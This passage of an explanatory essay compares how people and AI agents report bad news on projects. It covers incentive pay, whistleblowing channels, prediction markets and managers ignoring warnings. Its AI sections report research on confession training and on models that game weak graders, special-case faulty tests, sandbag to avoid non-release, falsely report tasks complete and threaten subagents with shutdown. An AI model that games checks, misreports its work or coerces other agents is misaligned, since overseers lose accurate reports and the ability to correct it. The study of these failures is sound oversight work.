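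Jensen describes managers at a heavy equipment manufacturer who shipped unfinished products from England to the Netherlands so that they could count the sales in time for their bonuses, then finished assembling them there at great cost. He also describes a regional head of sales at a beverage company who forecast low demand so that he could beat the forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's main product during an important holiday season.

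His remedy is to make pay rise in a straight line with results, regardless of the target. The hospital could pay $100,000 minus $500 for every day the work takes. A system ready on day 100 then earns the manager $50,000, whatever date she promised. She can give her real estimate because it does not affect her pay, and finishing a day earlier earns her only $500 more. A contract that charges for delay by the day is closer to this than one that pays a lump sum on completion. Promotions must not depend on the target either. And the hospital should not respond to a good result by setting a harder scale for the next year, or managers will learn to hold back.

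The main objection is that targets make people work harder. Jensen quotes the psychologist Edwin Locke's summary of more than 500 studies of goal setting, about 90 percent of which had positive results. One survey of studies in real organizations found that performance improved by 16 percent on average. Jensen replies that these studies rarely measured the harm done by false information. He guesses that the harm exceeds the benefits in most cases, but admits that good statistical evidence is lacking. He also thinks that productivity could rise by 50 to 100 percent where these problems exist. That estimate rests mainly on one man's records of a single machine shop, published in 1952.

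The only experiment on goals and lying that Jensen found supports his diagnosis better than his remedy. Schweitzer and colleagues measured how often participants who were close to a goal lied about their performance. They lied 48 percent of the time when they would earn money for meeting the goal and 34.8 percent of the time when they had a goal but no money at stake. In similar circumstances, participants asked only to do their best lied 14.8 percent of the time. The goal alone added 20 percentage points, and the money added another 13. A hospital that stops paying for the 1 June deadline but still shows it on every slide may therefore remove less than half of the extra lying.

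Straight-line pay also helps more with forecasts than with status reports. A manager whose pay rises with her results still gains by exaggerating them. The hospital's manager, for example, gains $5,000 by declaring the system finished ten days before it is. Jensen acknowledges this problem and relies on good controls and high penalties to address it. The manager also has no reason to volunteer bad news that might lead the hospital to cancel, so the hospital would still need something like Levitt and Snyder's payment.

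### How OpenAI rewards confessions

Under both schemes, the people who decide what a manager earns also learn what she admits. A developer training an AI model can separate the two. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession*, a second output in which it reports how far it met its instructions. The training works as follows:

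1. The model answers a request. The usual reward for an answer depends on many things, such as correctness, style and safety.
2. A message then asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.
3. A separate grading model scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. This score affects only the training of the confession. The reward for the answer stays the same, whatever the model admits.

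The researchers used the confession step 25 percent of the time, according to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter. Grading does not require advance knowledge of whether the model broke an instruction, so developers can use the method on ordinary training tasks as well as on specially built traps.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself. Unlike most people who turn themselves in, the model is rewarded for the report and also keeps whatever reward it earned by cheating. An honest report of good work is rewarded too, so the confession neither adds nor removes a reason to cheat. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

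### Why honesty may be the easiest way to earn the reward

Barak and colleagues expect a model that has learned to fool the first grader to be honest with the second, although it might learn to fool that one too. Suppose that on a hard programming task the model has a 10 percent chance of writing a real solution that passes the tests and a 50 percent chance of getting a fake one accepted, so faking earns more reward. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time. But a true confession is easy to write, because the model only has to show how it faked the result, and the grader can check just that part. If the grader accepts such a confession more than half the time, honesty earns more reward than lying.

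This depends on how often the grader accepts a false denial. If the grader accepted 95 percent of false denials but only 90 percent of true confessions, the model would get more reward by lying.

The researchers therefore tried the method with a deliberately weak grader. They asked the model to write texts with sentences of fixed lengths, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The grader counted badly, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length. In one published example, a sentence marked "(12)" has 11 words. As training went on, the grader missed more of these incorrect lengths.

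Although the same weak model graded the confessions, they became more accurate, and by the end the model writing them admitted to nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence that a grader too weak to judge the work can still reward honesty about it. However, counting the words in a sentence is easy once a confession points to it. Checking an admission that a security review was superficial would be much harder, and the experiment did not cover such cases.

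### How often the model failed to confess

On average across OpenAI's tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. Those cases include ones in which it followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If the model had broken its instructions in half of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9 percent of its violations.

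The average also conceals differences between tests. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an account of the research from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 tests, which means that in one test it hid more than half. It also gives these results for five tests of hallucination, in which a model states invented facts:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
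|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

(The four figures add up to only 95.3 percent.) The model did not confess to about 7 percent of its hallucinations. More than a fifth of its confessions were to hallucinations that had not happened, so a user who treated every confession as proof of a mistake would discard some good answers.

Models without confession training can make false confessions as well. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about four behaviours it had not been trained to show, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. Llama falsely confessed in 17.5 to 20 percent of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 percent. The rate evidently depends on the model, so a user should test a model on work known to be sound before relying on its confessions.

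When the trained GPT-5 failed to confess, OpenAI found that the cause was usually ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not detected. In the two-stage account of misreporting, confession training can therefore reduce bias but does little about status errors. If an agent has wrongly concluded that it read every file, its confession will repeat the error.

Barak and colleagues also mention the limit that a model may answer honestly only the questions its developers thought to ask. Confessions have a fixed structure, so a problem that fits none of the listed instructions can go unmentioned. Confessions also come after the work, so an agent may already have deleted the wrong patient's appointment by the time it admits the mistake. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, address this delay by training agents to raise an alarm while they are misbehaving.

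### Did the training make the model more honest?

An outside researcher who had worked on similar methods questioned what GPT-5 Thinking had learned from the training. The model already confessed fairly well beforehand. OpenAI's researchers examined its failures from before and after the training and found no case in which it had deliberately left something out. The training may therefore have taught it to write more thorough confessions without making it more honest.

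OpenAI's researchers agreed that the model had started from a good level and that they had not chosen their tests to provoke dishonest confessions. But they thought the confessions had become better and more precise, and they did not rule out a gain in honesty. In Barak and colleagues' comparison, the trained model was more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say only that it was unsure. It seemed to get worse on one test, in which a model deliberately answers badly because it has read that a high score will stop its release. On that test, it often admitted the wrong answers but not the reason for them.

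The dispute is partly about how to interpret the word-count experiment. The model's confessions improved while its answers got worse, which looks like a gain in honesty. The critic suspected that a model that has learned a trick may get better at describing it even without confession training. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the experiment without rewarding the confessions, which OpenAI had not done.

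Researchers at Anthropic also tried to get a model to reserve part of its output for the truth. None of their versions did better than training the model to be more honest in general, and the model repeated some of its lies there. They had trained on less realistic material than OpenAI, so the idea may still work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) takes the separation further by putting honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the main model works. Unlike confession training, which alters the model itself, training the add-on cannot change how the model does its job.

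In a small replication that used the same word-count task, the confessions of an open model with 8 billion parameters became more honest over 100 training steps. They stayed honest when the instructions mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against the model. When the instructions ordered the model to claim full compliance whether or not it had complied, it reported only about 3 percent of its failures.

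The replication is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. The model did not discover the false labels by itself, so the researcher told it to write a word count after each sentence. The confessions were graded by a program that counted words accurately, so the replication did not test whether honesty earns more reward than dishonesty when the grader is weak. Further tests on models without confession training did support OpenAI's explanation of the failures. Most of the incorrect confessions disappeared when the researcher made these models count every word before confessing.

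### Asking for bad news without special training

Users cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it for a confession. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. In 55 runs, the model passed by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. Ghosh then asked for a final report covering what it had changed, why, and anything else the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the special case.

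Before they were asked, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had disclosed nothing in any of their 52 runs. In most runs they had written no visible text, so they had not made a false report. A user who accepts finished code without a report may therefore miss an admission the model would have made if asked.

Other models have been less open. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), three models cheated in 264 runs of a programming test and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27 percent of those runs. One model dropped a rule that the specification required, then reported that all five tests passed.

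How the question is asked also matters. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 logs in which an agent had requested data that never arrived. The model had to answer a question that depended on the missing data and, in the same output, fill in a form with a section for unresolved matters. An AI judge found that 70 of the answers didn't mention that the data was missing, and neither did any of the 70 accompanying forms. In 70 cases the form explicitly said that nothing was unresolved.

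Yet when Rocchia asked the same model directly whether any request had left data missing, it said yes for all 110 logs he tried. The model could evidently detect the gap, but did not report it when asked only to list open matters. All 110 logs had a real gap, so the check does not show how often the model would report one that wasn't there. His form also differed from OpenAI's confessions in that the model wrote it together with the answer, and nobody had trained the model to fill it in or rewarded it separately for honesty. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

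For now, a user should ask the agent a separate, specific question after the work is done, such as "Which of these 40 files did you not open?" The answer could still be wrong, so the user should check it against the execution record.

### Why an employer can rarely separate the rewards

An executive who learns that a project manager hid a delay will probably remember it when choosing who leads the next project, even if she promised not to hold it against him. The manager knows this, so a bonus for honesty may not make up for what he expects to lose by confessing. When training an AI model, the developer can score a confession separately from the answer, and the model has no career that the admission could damage later.

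The executive also wants the news so that she can act on it. She may cancel the project, send in another team or move the deadline, and each of these affects what the manager will earn. During confession training, nobody cancels the task because of what the model admits. The admission is like the warning that led the hospital to renew its old licence. Giving that warning cost nothing, because the project and the bonus continued as before.

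Even an employer who could separate the rewards might not want to. If the hospital let a manager keep a bonus earned with a false report, and then paid her for admitting it, she could plan to collect both. The hospital would have paid both bonuses for a booking system that loses patients' allergy records. Courts usually give a thief a lighter sentence for pleading guilty, but they do not normally let him keep the money. An AI developer can tolerate giving a model both rewards in training, where a faked answer harms no one.

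Developers can also lose the separation if they use a model's confessions to train away the behaviour they reveal. The ML Safety Newsletter warns against this because such training favours models that misbehave and hide it as well as models that behave well. Similarly, an employer who dismisses everyone who admits a mistake keeps both the staff who made none and those who hid theirs.

An employer can come closest to OpenAI's method by asking the team what they knew, and when, after the project has ended and the bonuses have been paid. Their answers may improve estimates for the next project, but they come too late to save the finished one.

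## Trust, other reporting channels and managers who ignore warnings

A warning is most useful while the project can still change, which is also when giving it can harm an employee the most. *Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions* (2010) treats speaking up as a single judgment, in which the employee weighs the expected benefits of reporting against the expected harms. The tester who knows that the link to the patient records drops allergies might hope that somebody will repair it, but fear that the project manager will shout at her. In this model, features of her workplace matter mainly because they change the benefits or harms she expects. An anonymous reporting line, for example, would reduce the expected harm.

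Data from 159 experienced IT project managers largely supported the model. The model is simpler than the three-step account of whistle-blowing, in which the tester must also decide that reporting is her job. But like the role-playing experiments, it covers only what people intend to do.

If the model is right, even a perfectly safe reporting channel is not enough, because a tester who is sure that nobody will act has no reason to use it.

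Trust in a superior probably encourages employees to report bad news, since they expect less anger and more action. For *Can we talk?*, Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021) surveyed employees of a large healthcare organization over three weeks, asking about withholding bad news from a supervisor and blurring its unpleasant details. Employees with a good relationship with their supervisor felt more empowered, and those who felt empowered withheld less. The link was stronger where people were less preoccupied with the bottom line.

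The survey cannshow that a better relationship makes employees more candid, because supervisors may also give more freedom to employees who have been open with them. A sponsor cannot create trust in the month before a deadline, so many organizations give employees a way to report bad news without going through their boss.

### A project office or an anonymous line

In 2014, Keil and colleagues suggested that project managers also report to a project management office, a department that supports all of an organization's projects. According to a Dutch summary by the publisher Boom Management, the head of the office should mentor the project managers. If the hospital had such an office, someone could report the failed test to its head, who would not control that person's bonus or next job.

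It is hard to decide what he should do with the news. If he puts everything the project manager tells him in Monday's report to the sponsor, the project manager will soon treat him as another auditor, but if he keeps it all to himself, the sponsor learns nothing. The HS2 project representative had a similar conflict between advising and checking. The hospital could agree in advance that the office will pass on certain facts, such as an expected delay of more than four weeks, and keep the rest confidential.

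An anonymous line protects people who don't trust the office either. Such lines are common because the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and similar laws elsewhere require companies to set up whistle-blowing procedures (Lowry, Moody and colleagues, 2013, *The Drivers in the Use of Online Whistle-Blowing Reporting Systems*). They suit fraud better than ordinary delays, because an employee may feel silly using a fraud line to report that a module is three weeks late. The project manager can also guess who reported a failed test if only three people know about it.

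The recipient of an anonymous message also has less reason to believe it. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* found that anonymous whistle-blowers seemed less credible than identified ones when they could only send a message. There was no statistically significant difference when they and the investigator could write back and forth. This is plausible because the investigator can then ask which patients the test used and check the answer. A hospital that sets up an anonymous line should choose one that lets the investigator reply.

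### Betting on the deadline

An internal prediction market lets employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. Suppose the hospital creates a contract that pays 100 points if the booking system is running by 1 June. If the contract trades at 60 points, the traders give the project about a 60 percent chance of meeting that date. The tester who knows about the failed test can profit by selling at that price, and her selling pushes the price down. She does not have to accuse anyone or explain herself. The sponsor sees that confidence has fallen, but still has to find out why.

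Gerhard Ortner reported on prediction markets about project deadlines at Siemens in 1998, but most of the early trials were small. The best evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which covers markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Cowgill had helped to create Google's. Between 2005 and 2007, 1,465 Google employees traded on 270 questions, many of them about whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on prizes and awarded them by raffle, giving successful traders more tickets.

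The markets forecast better than the experts did, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz did not compare any market on a project's deadline with the project manager's reports. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had an average squared error 25 percent lower than the company forecaster's. The sample was small, and a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google, the comparison with experts covered demand for products, such as the number of Gmail users.

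Traders in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic about deadlines. For the 38 markets on project completion, the estimates imply that projects priced at a 60 percent chance of finishing on time had a real chance of about 33 percent. The bias was much smaller and not statistically significant in markets on demand and product quality. Employees have more control over deadlines than over demand or quality, so some may have bet on their own projects to impress management. Members of a project's team and their friends were indeed more likely to take the optimistic side.

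But strategy cannot be the whole explanation. New employees were more optimistic than others, and the bias grew on days after Google's share price rose, which looks more like the effect of a good mood than deliberate deception.

The optimism in Google's markets as a whole had disappeared by the end of the period. Traders who had done well in the past bet against the optimism, while those who had done badly tended to stop trading. Ford's markets for predicting which new car features would appeal to customers were also too optimistic, but the company changed their format after two weeks, too soon to tell whether they would have improved. In the summary of the published version of the study, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) mention an optimism bias only at Google.

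A new prediction market could therefore give a sponsor a second green report on a project that will be late. A market is more likely to help an organization that runs many projects and keeps the market going for years. It also needs traders who know something about the project but do not depend on its success. At Google, these traders were experienced engineers at headquarters. A hospital with one software project and eight people who understand it would probably do better to ask each of them privately for a completion date.

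A market also has no effect unless somebody acts on its prices. At Google, traders correctly doubted that the company would hire a senior executive it had been seeking for six quarters. Another executive responded by changing the plans for the job, and Google filled it that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it had forecast trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a famous failure.

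### When managers do not listen

Researchers call a recipient's failure to heed reported bad news the *deaf effect*. Managers may close a market for other reasons. They may already know about the trouble and want to avoid demoralizing the staff, or their lawyers may worry that employees will trade the company's shares on the information. Interviews with people who gave warnings provide clearer examples of the deaf effect.

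Keil (1998), in *Blowing the Whistle*, interviewed 42 information systems auditors and asked roughly 30 of them about reporting trouble on projects. Many who had reported it said that senior managers had ignored them. One had written report after report about a project before his managers took him out to lunch, thanked him and told him they no longer needed him. Another said he had never seen a company stop a system because of an internal audit report.

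A third auditor's team could not convince executives that a project was in serious trouble, because the head of information systems, the operations manager and the project manager all told them otherwise. The executives may reasonably have thought that three people who knew the project well were more likely to be right than one outsider. But all three would have looked bad if the auditor was right, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

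Some auditors did get their warnings heard. One who feared that a new system would crash the company's core business told the audit director, and together they stopped the project. He thought it helped that his department had presented itself as part of the team instead of as a policeman. It had offered to take the blame for bad news that a project manager was afraid to give the chief information officer. This approach would not work for every auditor, and one who becomes too friendly with the project may lose the independence that makes his warnings useful.

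The interviews cannot show how often managers ignore warnings. Keil stopped interviewing once he heard nothing new, which is a good way to find different kinds of experience but not to measure how common each one is. He also heard only the auditors' side, and managers are sometimes right to reject a warning.

Decision makers may resist warnings even from senior executives. Keil retells how the London Stock Exchange's chief executive struggled to persuade other decision makers that they might have to stop Taurus, a failed project to automate the settlement of trades on the exchange. The chief executive recalled that they were terrified and "wanted to believe I was wrong".

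### Judging the messenger

*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006) describes a role-playing experiment on how decision makers respond to a warning. Participants who found the warning relevant were willing to scale back or redirect the project. The reporter's credibility and gender both affected how relevant they found it.

Sponsors are right to consider the credibility of the person giving a warning, up to a point. A sponsor should take a database expert's warning about the database more seriously than a receptionist's. But the receptionist may be the first to notice that the system loses appointments, and she can be right about that without technical knowledge. A person's gender has no bearing on whether their warning is true. According to Boom Management's summary, executives also often take warnings less seriously from people who have no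 formal duty to check projects, which would include most of the programmers.

People who receive bad news may also come to dislike the person who delivers it, even if that person had nothing to do with it. John, Blunden and Liu (2019) found this in eleven experiments, reported in *Shooting the Messenger*. Big Think's *“Shooting the messenger” is a real condition, explain scientists* describes one in which participants could win an extra $2 in a random draw. Those who heard that they had lost found the person who told them less likeable, although nobody could have influenced the draw.

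Recipients disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. The dislike was also associated with a mistaken belief that the messenger had bad intentions, and it weakened when recipients knew the messenger meant well. John and colleagues explain the dislike as an attempt to make sense of a chance event by blaming somebody close to it.

The experiments measured dislike of a stranger over a $2 loss, which may not predict whether a sponsor would punish a project manager for reporting that a hospital's booking system is ten weeks late. The effect could be weaker at work because the sponsor knows the project manager, or stronger because the project manager may really be at fault. Still, the experiments suggest that a project manager should mention a possible delay early, to make the final news less of a shock, and explain why she is raising it. Sponsors should be most careful about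 their first reaction when the news surprises them.

That reaction also affects the next report. In APM's *When culture distorts reality* (2026), a practitioner who has sat on many project boards says that when someone raises a risk and the first response is to ask who owns it and why nobody noticed it sooner, people's later updates become more polished and their language softer. This is one person's experience, but it agrees with research on silence at work. Charalambos Iacovou, one of the researchers behind the 2014 advice, told Carrier Management (2014) that executives who do not take warnings seriously risk creating a climate of silence.

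### A procedure for handling warnings

It is hard to judge a warning fairly while surprised and annoyed with the person who gave it. A sponsor can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding beforehand what will happen when a warning arrives. Nobody seems to have tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a problem that research has found.

1. **Set a threshold before the work starts.** The hospital might agree to investigate if the expected delay exceeds four weeks, if the link fails the same test twice, or if anyone reports a danger to patients. The threshold should depend on what the warning describes, whoever gives it.
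2. **Name a person who must answer.** This should be someone who did not propose the project, such as a member of the hospital's board. He has to decide within a week whether to investigate, change the plan or carry on, and write down his reasons.
3. **Reply to the reporter.** He tells her what he decided and why, including when he thinks she is wrong, and what new evidence would change his mind.

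The threshold for investigating can be low. Suppose an independent test of the link costs $5,000, and a fault that nobody finds until after the launch would cost $200,000. If the test is sure to find the fault in time, it is worth running whenever the warning has more than a 2.5 percent chance of being right. If the test would find the fault only half the time, the chance must exceed 5 percent. Even a warning from someone the board member doubts can easily meet that threshold. Cancelling the project should require much stronger evidence.

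When the project manager and the tester disagree, the board member should ask both for evidence instead of counting who is on which side. He could have the link tested with ten patients the tester chooses. Asking for evidence would have been a better way to settle the disagreement between the auditor and the three managers than deciding who seemed most trustworthy.

Fixed thresholds also encourage people to stay just below them. Agencies in the state that Keil and colleagues studied allegedly split their work into pieces too small for the oversight board, and a project manager could likewise report a delay of three weeks and six days. The board member should therefore sometimes look into warnings below the threshold. The reply also matters, because an employee who hears nothing may conclude that reporting was pointless, even if the hospital repaired the fault the next day.

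### How AI agents respond to rank

An AI agent has no boss to trust and no colleagues who might guess that it complained, so an anonymous reporting line would not help it. But agents respond to the rank of whoever is talking to them, at least in role play. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested six models, the newest of which was GPT-5, by having pairs of agents act as people of different status, such as a manager and an employee or a head chef and a sous chef.

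In one experiment, one agent tried to change another's mind, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. Each conversation had two versions, which began with the same arguments and differed only in the agents' ranks. All six models were persuaded more often when the persuader had the higher rank, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. In another experiment, one agent asked the other for something it should refuse. GPT-5 complied with 7.4 percent of requests from a superior and 5.2 percent from a subordinate.

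In *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini told Science News that the models are copying patterns from the human conversations in their training data. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test where the effect comes from. Within each model family, the larger model showed a smaller effect.

Vijjini and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by describing it to the agents and telling them not to show it. This table gives the share of conversations in which the persuader succeeded:

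| | Lower-ranking persuader | Higher-ranking persuader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no instruction | 15.7% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5, told to show no effect of rank | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to show no effect of rank | 15.8% | 20.7% |

With the instruction, GPT-5 treated superiors and subordinates almost equally, but hardly anyone could persuade it anymore. Vijjini and colleagues count this as good control. It could be a serious fault in an agent that has to receive warnings, because the agent might disregard them no matter who gives them. The smaller Llama model remained open to persuasion but kept most of its bias.

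The study did not test whether agents report honestly to people of different rank. An agent that defers more to a superior might also agree more readily with an executive who insists that a project is on schedule, but nobody has shown this. To test whether rank affects honest reporting, a user could give an agent the same task with a broken tool several times, describing the user as a chief executive in half the runs and as a trainee in the others, and compare how often the agent mentions the fault. In the meantime, a user loses little by leaving job titles and hoped-for conclusions out of the prompt.

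### AI agents that manage other agents

When one agent supervises another, it has to decide what to tell the human above them both. The group Compassion in Machine Learning tested how agents handle a subordinate that will not do its job (summarized in CaML, 2026). The agent under test worked in a simulated office and needed another agent, Atlas, to do a simple task such as writing up meeting notes. Atlas always politely declined. The agent could message Atlas again, report the task as complete or report it as failed.

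Two of the six models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes falsely reported that the task was complete. The researchers ran 30 conversations with each model in each of two versions of the test, one with an option to report failure and one without. Without the option, Grok and Gemini each fabricated success in at least 20 of the 30 conversations. With it, Grok never did so and Gemini did so once. The other four models did not fabricate success in either version.

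Having no honest option therefore does not force an agent to lie, but it can make an agent that is prone to lying much more likely to do so. The effect is even stronger than the one Guo and colleagues found when they gave agents a tool for reporting failure, perhaps because Atlas refused outright and left the agent no substitute.

Warning the supervising agent that it would be taken off the account for failing made Gemini more likely to fabricate success but made little difference to Grok. Without the honest option, Gemini fabricated success in about 20 of 30 conversations when it was warned and in 5 of 30 when it was not.

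The agents also put pressure on Atlas. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok and Gemini threatened its existence in 89 of 120 conversations, for instance by warning that it would be shut down. In a later repetition of the test, Anthropic's two models did so in 1 of 60 conversations. Calling the agent under test a manager instead of a colleague made most of the first four models threaten Atlas more often. Having the option to report failure honestly did not reduce the threats.

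These threats could affect whether reports are true, as well as how Atlas is treated. Xu and colleagues found that threats make agents misreport more often, so a frightened project manager and a threatened subagent might both tell their superior that unfinished work is done. The supervising agent could then believe the false report and pass it on. The experiment could not show this, because Atlas refused whatever the other agent said. Researchers could test this by letting the subordinate choose between refusing, doing the work and pretending to have done it.

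The test also used an artificial office, and DeepSeek's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 10 of 30 conversations. The researchers have since added newer models to their public results, so the figures for these six should not be generalized to current agents. But a user who sets up a supervising agent can already give it an explicit way to report failure. The user can also read some of the messages it sends to its subordinates, while few executives can read their managers' conversations.

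### One person and many agents

A sponsor usually receives a few reports a month, but someone who runs a team of agents may receive hundreds a day. Suppose 50 agents each complete ten tasks a day for one employee, and 3 percent of their 500 reports contain an honest warning. If each of the 15 warnings takes her 20 minutes, she will need five hours a day for them. She will probably start to skip some, with much the same result as if she did not want to hear them.

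Grouping the warnings by cause would save much of that time. If 12 of the 15 come from the same broken search tool, she has four problems instead of 15, which would take 80 minutes at the same pace. A program can do some of the grouping by comparing error messages. A supervising agent could also do it, but like the second manager in the example of green shifting, it would then decide which reds reach the top. It should pass on the original wording of every warning above a set threshold, with its summary beside them.

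She should also be careful about treating agreement between agents as confirmation. Suppose 49 agents report that the patient database works and one reports that it rejects new records. If the 49 only looked up existing patients, they could not have noticed the fault, so the one warning is more informative than their 49 reports. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake for the same reason. Google's markets improved because experienced employees bet against the optimists, but in a market of 50 identical agents, there might be none to bet against the others unless the agents had seen different evidence.

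The procedure for human warnings needs some changes for AI agents. The employee can let a program investigate minor warnings, for example by rerunning a failed test, and keep her time for warnings about problems that could harm patients or affect many tasks. Someone still has to be responsible for answering the serious ones. If each of three employees assumes that another is reading the agents' reports, an honest warning can go unread.

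Thanks may encourage an employee to report the next problem, but not an agent that has no memory of its last task. It helps to repair a broken tool the agent has reported, or to record the answer to its question in the instructions that every agent reads, so that other agents do not run into the same problem. An agent that has paused to ask whether it may go on without some missing records needs an answer before it continues. If nobody is available to answer, its instructions should tell it to stop and leave the task marked as unfinished.
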